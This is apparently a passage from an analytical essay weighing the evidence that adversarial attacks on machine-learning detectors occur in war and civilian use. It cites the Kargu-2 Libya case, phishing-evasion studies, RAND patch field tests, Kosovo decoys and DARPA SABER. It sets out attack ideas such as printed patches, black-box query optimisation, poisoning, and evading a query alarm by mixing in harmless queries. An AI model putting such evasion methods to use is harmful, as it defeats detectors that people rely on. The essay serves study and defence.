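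The word "or" does not make clear which weapons carried out the attacks, and "remotely" could suggest that an operator was involved. The next sentence describes how the systems were programmed, but not a particular flight in which one lost its link or operated without it. The Panel gave no time, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack. Its list of embargo violations gives 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, as the date the Kargu-2 transfer was identified.

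News outlets covered the paragraph about two months after the report came out. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* raised the possibility that an autonomous drone had killed people for the first time, and mentioned that someone had found the remains of a Kargu-2 in Libya. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) pointed out that the Panel had not said whether there were casualties. KPBS (2021), an American public radio station, made a similar point about deaths.

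*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, includes one of the more careful articles, by James Vincent in The Verge. Vincent correctly noted that the Panel never said outright that autonomous drones had killed anyone. But he also wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from harassment by drones. In the UN text, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the Panel named in the previous sentence.

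Experts disagreed about what the paragraph implied. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the fighting, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is safer, because the paragraph gives clearer evidence that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously than that it did so in the attack.

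Better footage might not have helped because, as Kallenborn explained, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Wreckage would not easily show which mode was used either. A V2U without a radio cannot receive an operator's commands, but a Kargu-2 is built for both modes and would carry the same parts in either. An investigator would need the drone's settings for that flight, a record of its data link or an account from the person who launched it. The Panel may have had such evidence from a confidential source, but it did not publish any. The people most likely to know are the crews who launched the drones and the Turkish advisers who worked with them.

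## What do civilian systems show, where attacks are easier to record?

A company that runs a phishing detector has most of the evidence that outsiders lacked in the Kargu-2 case. Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or shop to steal passwords, and security companies use machine learning to recognise them. The company knows which model it was running and can store every page with its score. Criminals also make money by getting pages past the detector. If attackers commonly used computation to design their attacks on machine learning, somebody should have noticed it in logs like these.

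### Nine thousand uncertain samples

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial attacks on civilian systems. The title refers to the many published attacks that are computed from a model's gradients. The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector it had in use.

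In July 2022 alone, the detector gave about 9,000 samples scores close to the boundary between phishing and legitimate pages, so human experts had to sort them. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the samples by hand and found that the vast majority were out of distribution. They attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

The researchers then examined a small subset of the remaining pages. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages that the researchers classed as evasive. These pages used simple tricks that phishers have known for decades. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) list the tricks in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* as blurring, cropping and misspelling, and add that none of the pages used an existing adversarial attack. For example, a phisher might blur a bank's logo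 just enough that the software fails to recognise it but a customer still does.

This is good evidence about the pages in the sample, but a page entered the sample only if the detector gave it a borderline score. Some computed attacks search for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, which would leave a page near the boundary, where the experts would see it. An attacker who changed the page further, until it scored as clearly legitimate, would have kept it out of the sample. An army that reviewed only video frames with borderline detector scores would miss the same kind of attack.

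The pages also don't show how their makers chose the tricks. Someone may have blurred a logo by hand, or a program may have tried 500 blurs and kept the best one. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted that real attackers might compute gradients, but wrote that "we cannot prove it (yet)". They called for more research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

One reason phishers might not bother with computation is that knowledge of phishing can be enough to get past a detector. In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose inner workings they could not see, using as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last.

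### What 139 practitioners reported

Most companies don't publish their logs, but researchers can ask the people who run the models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 (17.3%) said somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only five of those 24 (3.6% of all respondents) described adversarial machine learning. Six others described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as hijacked computers, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

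Even some of the five cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants flooded a system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other described employees of a partner company who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

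Leaving out the two vehicle cases would lower the share to 2%, and counting all nine unclear replies as attacks would raise it to 10%. Neither figure is an attack rate for industry as a whole, because Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities. One person they approached declined for confidentiality reasons.

Another participant described an accident that looked like poisoning. Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one. An army that collects thousands of pictures of one enemy truck could damage its own detector in a similar way and suspect the enemy of poisoning the data.

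### What counts as a case?

Two public registers collect such incidents, with different standards. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, illustrated with case studies. Eykholt and colleagues note that these case studies include both attacks found in real use and exercises by red teams. An ATLAS case can therefore describe an attack that worked but that no criminal or enemy ever used.

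The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI, whether or not anybody attacked the system. It includes military events such as the Bumblebee strike of 2025, in which nobody had tried to fool the drone's software. A successful evasion attack would fit the database less well, because few people would report a drone's failure to destroy a truck as harm.

The word "incident" can also make a case sound more sophisticated than it was. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces an ATLAS entry, labelled an incident, that reports adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The entry closely resembles the case that Apruzzese and colleagues investigated, where the evidence was of blurred logos and misspelt words. Someone who read only the entry could easily picture criminals running published algorithms.

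### Eight "real-world" attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined whether the best-known civilian cases were real-world attacks. They counted an attack as real-world only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and the attacker intended harm. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added some widely cited research that claimed to be practical. They left out cases that no other source described and cases carried out without any computation.

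They also looked for six weaknesses in each case:

- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.
- The defender could have largely prevented it without changing the model.
- It took place only in an academic setting, with selected data.
- Academics carried it out under realistic conditions, but without malice.
- A third party found the weakness and told the victim, and nobody may ever have exploited it.

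Eight cases remained. Five of them were demonstrations by researchers.

| Target | Who was behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Researchers | They added text from the product's list of trusted files to malware, which then passed as harmless |
| Machine translation service | Researchers | They trained a copy of the model on its answers |
| Face recognition | Researchers | They printed a pattern to wear on a hat |
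| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers | They built a copy of the filter from scores that it had left in emails |
| Voice identification | Researchers | They played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker |
| Clearview AI, a face recognition company | Researchers found the leak | A badly configured server exposed code and data; nobody is known to have used them for an attack |
| Chinese tax system | Criminals | They got past a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes |
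| Google search | Google accused Microsoft | Google said that Bing was copying its results; Microsoft denied copying them in the way described |

Only the tax fraud clearly involved a malicious attacker and a real victim. The criminals used a modified phone that sent false images to the face check in place of its camera feed, and obtained about $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues count this as genuine evasion but describe it as closer to brute force. It was also unusually easy to confirm because the government had fraudulent invoices to investigate, whereas a truck that passes a drone undetected leaves no comparable record.

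The low count depends partly on what qualifies as an attack. Raff and colleagues excluded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages, because the users did it without computation. The same rule would exclude hand-painted stripes on a truck, even if somebody proved that they had fooled a Hornet. If adversarial machine learning means any deliberate effort to make a trained model err, both Tay and the blurred logos belong on the list.

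None of the audit's eight cases is military, but that is weak evidence about war because the audit appeared in 2023, when Russia and Ukraine were only starting to put recognition software on drones. The 2025 version still had eight cases.

Raff and colleagues also recommend that companies check a random sample of their models' decisions. The sample would include pages that the detector had confidently passed, which the phishing study missed. If experts checked 300 random decisions and found no attacks, the company could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 1% of the total (3/300), provided the experts could recognise an attack when they saw one. An army could do the same with stored reconnaissance video, where a person can see both the truck and its stripes, but the sample would not include decisions made by a strike drone that never came back.

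### Do attackers compute their attacks now?

The phishing data and the practitioner survey both date from 2022, and the cost of writing attack software has changed since then. The poster for the phishing study quotes a comment that the expensive part of such a crime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. AI coding assistants now do much of this engineering, so a criminal who found such a tool too expensive to build in 2022 might not today.

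Recent papers offer little new evidence about what criminals do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) deals with software that watches network traffic for break-ins. It repeats an earlier observation by Apruzzese and co-authors that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that intruders might not use them because they can't see inside the model, the systems don't accept queries from outsiders, and changing one feature of network traffic may disturb others that depend on it. These reasons are sensible, but the paper's discussion of them presents no new logs from real break-ins.

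*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises a problem with this question. An attacker can change a file at random, see how the model responds, keep the best version and repeat. This method uses no gradients, but the attacker still uses a model to compute the result. Applied to a truck, the same method would produce an optimised pattern. Evidence that real attackers avoid gradients therefore doesn't show that they avoid using computation to optimise their attacks.

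Phishers have continued to use simple methods. Some remove the logo that a detector checks for. Others show harmless content to visitors that seem to be security software, so the model never receives the real page. Jeon, Son and Hong (2025) wrote that nobody yet understood well how recent phishing detectors would stand up to determined evasion. Simple tricks probably remain common, but this evidence does not show that investigators have looked thoroughly for computed attacks since 2022 and found none.

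### Are armies like fraudsters?

The preference for simple methods probably carries over to war. An army that wants to protect a truck can hang a net over it, jam the drone or shoot it down, and painting stripes on the truck takes only a brush and paint. The phishing study also supports the expectation that most detector failures have ordinary causes, since most of the uncertain pages were merely unfamiliar.

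Cost is a weaker reason to avoid adversarial attacks when the target is valuable. A phisher loses little when one page fails and can put up another within minutes. Computing and printing a pattern would cost very little compared with a bomber, so an air force has a reason to try it even if it is unlikely to work. For an army, the expensive steps are getting the enemy's model and testing the pattern.

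Unlike a truck crew, fraudsters quickly find out which of their tricks work, so they can test them more easily. Suppose a trick raises the share of phishing pages that get past a detector from 20% to 40%. By the formula used earlier for trucks, a phisher would need about 80 pages with the trick and 80 without it to notice the difference. The phisher could put them all up in a day and see from the stolen passwords which ones had worked.

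Eykholt and colleagues measured how much attackers depend on feedback by making 100 attempts to fool a small image classifier. An attacker who could see only the model's answers needed about 63 queries on average, compared with about 7 for an attacker with full access to the model. A simple alarm that checked the last 50 queries for near-copies caught 76 of 100 attempts by the attacker who saw only answers, but an attacker could avoid it almost every time by mixing in enough harmless queries.

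A painter who could learn only from passing drones would therefore have to repaint dozens of times without getting reliable answers. But an army with readable software from a captured drone can run as many queries as it likes on its own computers. The drone's owner will have no log of these queries, whereas query logs make some attacks on civilian systems easy to record.

In their civilian audit, Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies need no special protection, but they make an exception for models that customers can take apart, as researchers did with Cylance's antivirus software. An enemy could do the same with a drone that crashes behind its lines. Raff and colleagues also say governments are at special risk, because their adversaries are states that can pursue many kinds of attack at once. The finding that ordinary criminals rarely need computed attacks is therefore a poor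 guide to what a well-equipped army would do.

States can also delay using an attack that works, whereas a fraudster needs money and will probably use it often enough for somebody to notice. Britain kept its radar-confusing foil unused for more than a year after successful trials, and an army could likewise save an optimised pattern for one important operation. Even complete civilian logs would be misleading about such an attack, because they record only the attacks people use.

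Attacks on civilian systems are also easier to record because outsiders can test the products. Researchers bought or queried these systems, published their results and often told the companies, which then had a reason to respond. Five of the eight cases listed are demonstrations of this kind, and the other three are a data leak, a tax fraud and a dispute between two search engine companies. Researchers can't buy the detector from a Hornet or a V2U, so the military record lacks such demonstrations.

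## How much does the lack of confirmed cases tell us?

No public case from combat establishes all four facts. The lack of such a case is evidence against regular use of adversarial attacks, but its strength depends on how likely the attacks would have been to come to light. It nearly rules out regular use if somebody would almost certainly have confirmed an attack by now, but is very weak evidence if attacks would almost certainly have stayed unknown.

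### Putting numbers on the silence

Let p be the probability an observer gives to regular use before looking at the public record. Let d be the detection probability for that use as a whole, meaning the chance that at least one attack would by now have become publicly known as a confirmed case. Suppose also that nobody ever confirms an attack that did not happen. After finding no confirmed cases, the observer should give regular use a probability of

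p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The formula is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary wars. If p is 0.3, armies use attacks regularly in 300 of them. If d is 0.1, 30 of those 300 wars produce a confirmed case and 270 do not. The other 700 wars produce none either, so 970 wars have no confirmed case. Armies use attacks regularly in 270 of those 970, or 28%. If d is 0.8, only 60 of the 300 wars produce no confirmed case, and the share falls to 60 out of 760, or 8%.

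| Probability before looking | After silence, if d = 0.1 | If d = 0.5 | If d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 23% |

These inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured p or d. But the table shows why two informed people can disagree about the same record. With d at 0.1, a sceptic who starts at 10% ends at 9%, and a worried officer who starts at 60% ends at 57%. To settle their disagreement, they would need other evidence, such as field tests or the cost of an attack.

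The formula also assumes that there are no false confirmations. But some news outlets relied on thin evidence when they treated the tyres on Russian bombers as a confirmed success. If such mistakes can happen in a war without attacks, a lack of confirmed cases is slightly weaker evidence that no attacks took place than the formula suggests.

### Paint, image files and training data

The value of d differs between kinds of attack, and for bold paint it also depends on which question is being asked. Soldiers and bloggers photograph vehicles constantly, so an army could not have kept large numbers of striped trucks secret for long. If regular use of striped trucks had a 95% chance of leading to published photographs, an observer who initially thought such use 30% likely should have lowered that estimate to 2% while no photographs had appeared. Such photographs began to circulate at the end of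 May 2026.

It is much harder to learn whether the paint fools detectors. The army flying the drones would have to notice the misses, establish the cause and let the result become public. If the chances of those steps are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, d is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, and the lack of a confirmed case should lower a 30% estimate only to 25%. These guesses are probably too high, since an army that confirmed the effect would have good reasons to hide it.

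Outsiders cannot see a slight change to the pixels of a stored satellite image, and the army that owns the image may not notice it either. In a poisoning attack, the attacker may have added bad training data years before the model made a mistake, and the mistake may look like the result of careless training.

| What is in regular use | Assumed d | Probability after silence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
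| Bold paint, whether or not it works | 0.95 | 2% |
| Bold paint that fools detectors | 0.21 | 25% |
| Subtle changes to image files | 0.1 | 28% |
| Poisoned training data | 0.05 | 29% |

When d is low, the lack of confirmed cases barely changes an estimate, but a low d does not make the attack more likely. Someone who gave regular poisoning a 5% chance beforehand should still give it just under 5%.

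### What a clean review would show

An army could get better evidence by reviewing its own detectors' failures. Suppose analysts examine 300 randomly chosen failures and attribute none of them to an attack. If they would have recognised every attack, they can be about 95% confident that attacks cause less than 1% of failures, by the same calculation as in the civilian example (3/300). If they would have recognised only 20% of attacks, the limit rises to 5% (1% / 0.2).

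If attacks caused 5% of the 300 failures, or around 15, the analysts would miss all of them about one time in twenty. If the analysts recognised only 2% of attacks, finding none would be compatible with attacks causing half of all failures.

The 20% is invented, but an army could measure the real figure by mixing recordings of staged attacks into the files without telling the analysts. If the analysts found 10 out of 50, the true share would probably be between about 11% and 33%, which would put the limit on attacks between roughly 3% and 9%. The result would still cover only failures that somebody had recorded.

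### Are attacks rare because they are impractical?

The lack of confirmed cases has at least three possible explanations. Attacks may be rare because they are impractical, they may go unrecorded, or they may happen mainly as improvised patterns such as hand-painted stripes.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argued in detail that such attacks are impractical. They imagined an American force looking for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages, and concluded that attacks meant to hide the object pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker needs to know a lot about the model, they argued, and often has cheaper methods that work better. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks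 and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

In one field test, researchers drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They computed adversarial patches against three detectors, with complete knowledge of each. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection rates fell nearly to zero. The printed patches had much less effect. At 100 feet, they made the detectors mark the Jeep as two objects, which would hardly hide it. Above about that height, the camera could no longer pick out the pattern clearly, and the effect stopped.

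Surveillance aircraft fly much higher, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. That estimate does not apply to a Hornet, which reportedly locks on at 300–500 metres, but even 300 metres is about ten times as far as 100 feet. With the same camera and lens, a pattern has to be about ten times as wide to look the same at that distance, so a one-metre patch would have to be ten metres wide, about the length of a large truck. This is a serious problem for finely computed patches, but less so for broad stripes that cover the whole vehicle.

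Another of their calculations depends on how long the drone watches. If a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They thought a clever program could track the vehicle from those detections. That might work for a surveillance drone that circles for an hour, but a strike drone that sees a truck for four seconds would get about one detection, and a tracker that requires detections in four out of five frames would ignore it. The calculation also assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but successive frames show the same paint in the same light, so a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next.

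Their experiment on what the attacker knows supports their conclusion less. They trained a simple classifier that labelled 73% of small photographs correctly. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who used different training data and guessed the model's design wrongly still cut it to 18%. The researchers warned that the pictures were very uniform, which may have made the second attacker's stand-in unusually close to the real model. Still, the result suggests that an army without the enemy's model can greatly reduce its accuracy if it can alter the pixels directly.

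To make subtle changes to an enemy's image files, an attacker first has to break into the enemy's network. Zhang and colleagues did not study such attacks, but pointed out that an intruder could also do more destructive things inside the network. This is a reason to start with a lower p for subtle changes to image files. If p starts at 10% instead of 30%, the estimate after accounting for the lack of confirmed cases is 9%, which is low almost entirely because p started low.

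They also expected a combination of sensors to defeat most attacks, since a printed patch does not fool radar. Their own case study shows that combining sensors does not guarantee this protection. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of her movement.

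### Do attacks happen without leaving a record?

Zhang and colleagues gave a reason to expect a lack of confirmed cases even if attacks do happen. They wrote that a defender is at a disadvantage in noticing attacks that hide objects, because attackers design them to go unnoticed. They estimated that the defender would need days to weeks to develop a response and only hours to send out a software update. They gave no figure for how long it would take to notice the attack, since that depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts.

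The argument that attacks go unrecorded relies on this difficulty and on the armies' reasons for secrecy. Both are real and would explain why evidence is missing if attacks occurred, but neither is evidence that they did. Anyone who makes this argument should be able to name a finding that would count against it. For example, if an army reran its detectors on several thousand archived pictures of painted trucks and found no more misses than with plain trucks on the same roads, unrecorded successes with that paint would become much less likely.

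### Are most attacks improvised?

Crude measures did well in some of RAND's other experiments. When Zhang and colleagues simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, though retraining brought it back to 56%. They also tested software that identifies people by their voices, which was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. A computed attack lowered that to 70%, adding static to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate to 32%. This comparison favours the crude methods, because the computed attack was originally designed for software that transcribes speech.

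These results and the photographs from Ukraine fit the civilian finding that phishers mostly use simple tricks. But outsiders would see mostly bold, improvised paint even if other attacks were just as common, because paint is the only kind they can photograph. Suppose an army paints 100 trucks by hand and alters 100 satellite images. If the public learns of 60 of the trucks and one of the images, 98% of the known cases will be painted trucks.

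The readings can also be true at the same time. Crews might paint most patterns by hand, a few of the patterns might work, and the successes might go unrecorded. The readings still lead to different expectations.

| Reading | What further evidence should show | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare because impractical | Patterns fail at combat distances in tests of fielded detectors; armies lose interest in them | Makers and buyers of AI weapons |
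| Happening but unrecorded | Old footage contains unexplained extra misses; documents and memoirs describe attacks years later | Companies that sell protection, researchers who study attacks and agencies that fund them |
| Mainly improvised | Patterns differ from unit to unit; any unfamiliar bold paint works about equally well; retraining removes the effect | Truck units that want a cheap defence; drone makers who can promise a quick fix |

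A computed pattern would probably show up differently in photographs. An army that had paid for one would want to copy it exactly, so the same complicated mosaic should appear on many trucks of the same model.

The lack of confirmed cases hardly helps to choose between the three readings. Suppose an observer starts out thinking they are equally likely, and puts the chance of seeing no confirmed cases at 100% if attacks are rare, 90% if they go unrecorded and 80% if they are mainly improvised. Seeing no confirmed cases then changes the probabilities from 33% each to 37%, 33% and 30% respectively.

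A source's interests are a reason to check its claims, but they aren't enough to reject them. RAND's sponsor helped set the scenario, and the study left out decoys partly because of the sponsor's preferences. This influence limits what the study covers, but it doesn't change what the drone filmed at 100 feet.

### Kosovo, a year later

NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo shows how long deception can go undetected, even when the side that was fooled looks for it. The deception targeted pilots and analysts rather than trained models. General Henry Shelton, the most senior US officer, said NATO aircraft had destroyed around 120 tanks, about 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery and mortar pieces, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*.

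NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, dismissed a Serbian general's account as disinformation, but his staff told him it might be true. At the end of June 1999, Clark sent 30 experts to Kosovo to find out. Dejevsky (2000) reports in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US air force* that they spent weeks searching on foot and by helicopter.

In May 2000 Newsweek published some of the team's findings. The bombing had been very accurate against fixed targets such as bunkers and bridges, but one member of the team said "we were spoofed a lot". The Serbs had protected one bridge by building a fake 300 yards upstream, made of plastic sheeting stretched across the river, which NATO had "destroyed" many times. They had also made fake artillery pieces out of long black logs and old truck wheels.

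The magazine counted verified losses of 14 tanks, 18 armoured carriers and 20 artillery pieces, according to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*. Dejevsky adds that the team had evidence for only 58 successful strikes, while NATO had listed 744 as confirmed.

The US Air Force disputed this. Newsweek called the document a suppressed report, but *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) calls it a working draft by part of the team that had examined Serbian equipment in Kosovo. According to the magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, Brigadier General John Corley, who led the Air Force's analysis, denied that anyone had suppressed a study.

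The difference between 120 and 14 tanks does not measure how many decoys worked, because some of it comes from what each side counted. If a bomb wrecked a tank and the Serbs towed it away, an inspector would find nothing, so 14 is best treated as a minimum. But the higher figures relied on judgements about which claims were believable. According to a critical letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pilots claimed 181 tank hits, of which US Air Forces in Europe considered 124 plausible and another analysis centre 110. The letter also quotes the inspectors' view that pilots had probably misidentified some military vehicles and even many civilian ones.

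The public learned of the false bridge about 11 months after the bombing ended, and only because inspectors could walk along the river. No neutral team can inspect the supply roads in Ukraine in the same way.

Because evidence can surface late, d grows with time. If regular attacks had a 10% chance of becoming public within a year and a 50% chance within ten, an observer who initially put the probability of such attacks at 30% would lower it to 28% after one year without a confirmed case and to 18% after ten.

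### What nobody has found

People who suspect hidden deception sometimes cite a maxim from Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance specialist who had been in charge of verification at the US arms control agency. An early printed version is in a newspaper article, *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?* (Moss, 1979), which appears to give Katz's basic argument as "we have never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden". SALT was the series of US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The article refers readers to a monograph that Katz had just published, *Verification and SALT* (Katz, 1979).

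The talks also had a visibility problem, because the Americans could not count Soviet missiles. In 1972 they had agreed to count launchers instead, which were then mostly conspicuous concrete silos. Moss relays the warning that the Soviet Union did not have to keep its missiles in conspicuous places. Outsiders who study painted trucks have a similar problem, because they can count the painted trucks but not the weapons that miss them.

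The maxim is true by definition, because if the Americans found a missile, the Russians had not hidden it successfully. It would be equally true if the Russians had hidden 500 missiles or none, so it cannot help anyone decide between the two. In the formula for silence, 1 − d is never more than 1, so the probability after silence is never higher than p. It is therefore a mistake to become more convinced of hidden attacks because nobody has found any.

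The maxim is still a useful warning against judging an opponent by its failed attempts. Suppose the Soviets had made 60 poor attempts to hide missiles and 40 good ones, and the CIA had found 50 of the poor ones and two of the good ones. From those 52, its analysts would have concluded that 96% of Soviet camouflage was poor.

Katz raised a different doubt in a secret paper written around 1970 for the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites. A CIA report had described Soviet attempts to deceive cameras as infrequent and mostly poor. Katz questioned whether those attempts were genuine and whether they were the best the Soviets could do, and suggested that the Soviets might want the Americans to think they were bad at camouflage. A badly hidden site could be a decoy meant to keep analysts busy while the real work went on elsewhere.

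In the same paper, Katz answered an objection based on probability. His critics accepted that the Soviets might hide ten missiles, but argued that they could not hide 500 because someone would find at least one. If each missile had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all 500 would stay hidden would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Katz replied that this calculation requires the discoveries to be independent. He suggested that the silos could be dug at night inside ordinary light-industrial buildings, while normal work went on around the edges during the day. If photographs could not reveal one such silo, they would not reveal the other 499 either.

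For attacks on detectors, d, the chance that at least one attack would have become public, also depends on whether the attacks would stay hidden for separate reasons or a shared one. If an army made 500 successful attacks and each had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, d would be above 99%, and the lack of a public case would almost rule out those attacks. But if the drones never save the frames that would reveal an attack, all 500 stay unknown for the same reason. If there is an 80% chance that a shared obstacle like this hides every attack, d is at most about 20%, however many attacks there were.

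Katz's reply has a weakness, because a single discovery can expose every use of a shared method. One defector who knew about the silos could have exposed the whole programme, and one captured file could expose a computed pattern on hundreds of trucks. Katz thought that even hard proof might stay secret, since officials would be reluctant to show it or to give up a treaty. Proof of a computed pattern could also stay secret, but it would exist and might come out later.

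In *Strategic Denial and Deception*, Godson and Wirtz (2000) describe how American concern about this kind of deception has risen and fallen since the Second World War. They mention a 1976 exercise in which the White House had competing teams assess the Soviet threat, and a period of euphoria after the Cold War. If opinion moves that much, people are probably filling gaps in the evidence with their general view of the opponent, which is p in the formula.

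### Experiments instead of argument

Katz wanted to replace such arguments with an experiment called Hiders and Finders. One team would secretly build missile sites somewhere in a quarter of a million square miles of the United States, and another would try to find them from the air. He wrote that he had briefed about a hundred audiences on the idea over some twelve years, and that nobody had yet run the exercise. The exercise would have given the United States a measured detection rate, much as staged attacks would for analysts who review a detector's failures.

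DARPA's SABER programme is a partial equivalent for military AI. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the programme that March, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that no well-developed capability existed to assess AI systems already in the field for vulnerabilities. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, more cautiously describes a "limited ability" to do so. A trade magazine article, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025), went further than both and stated that there were no ways to assess such systems.

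On either wording, the lack of reported weaknesses in American systems in early 2025 was poor evidence that they had none. An army that rarely tests its detectors against attacks would probably also be slow to recognise a real attack, which is a reason to assume a low d.

SABER is meant to last 24 months and to test ground and air vehicles in a series of exercises. HigherGov's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) lists 3 June 2025 as the final deadline for proposals, so on that schedule the programme would finish in 2027 at the earliest. DARPA's programme page describes SABER's aims but gives no results.

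A red team could succeed in these exercises without using a pattern. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer environment a model runs in also counts as an attack. An outsider would need to know which method the red team used before drawing any conclusion about painted trucks.

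The exercises could show whether attacks work outside the laboratory, which would help test RAND's view that they are impractical. They would show less about whether an enemy has already used one. To estimate d, the red team would have to attack on some days and not others, without telling the vehicles' operators which, and record how often the operators noticed.
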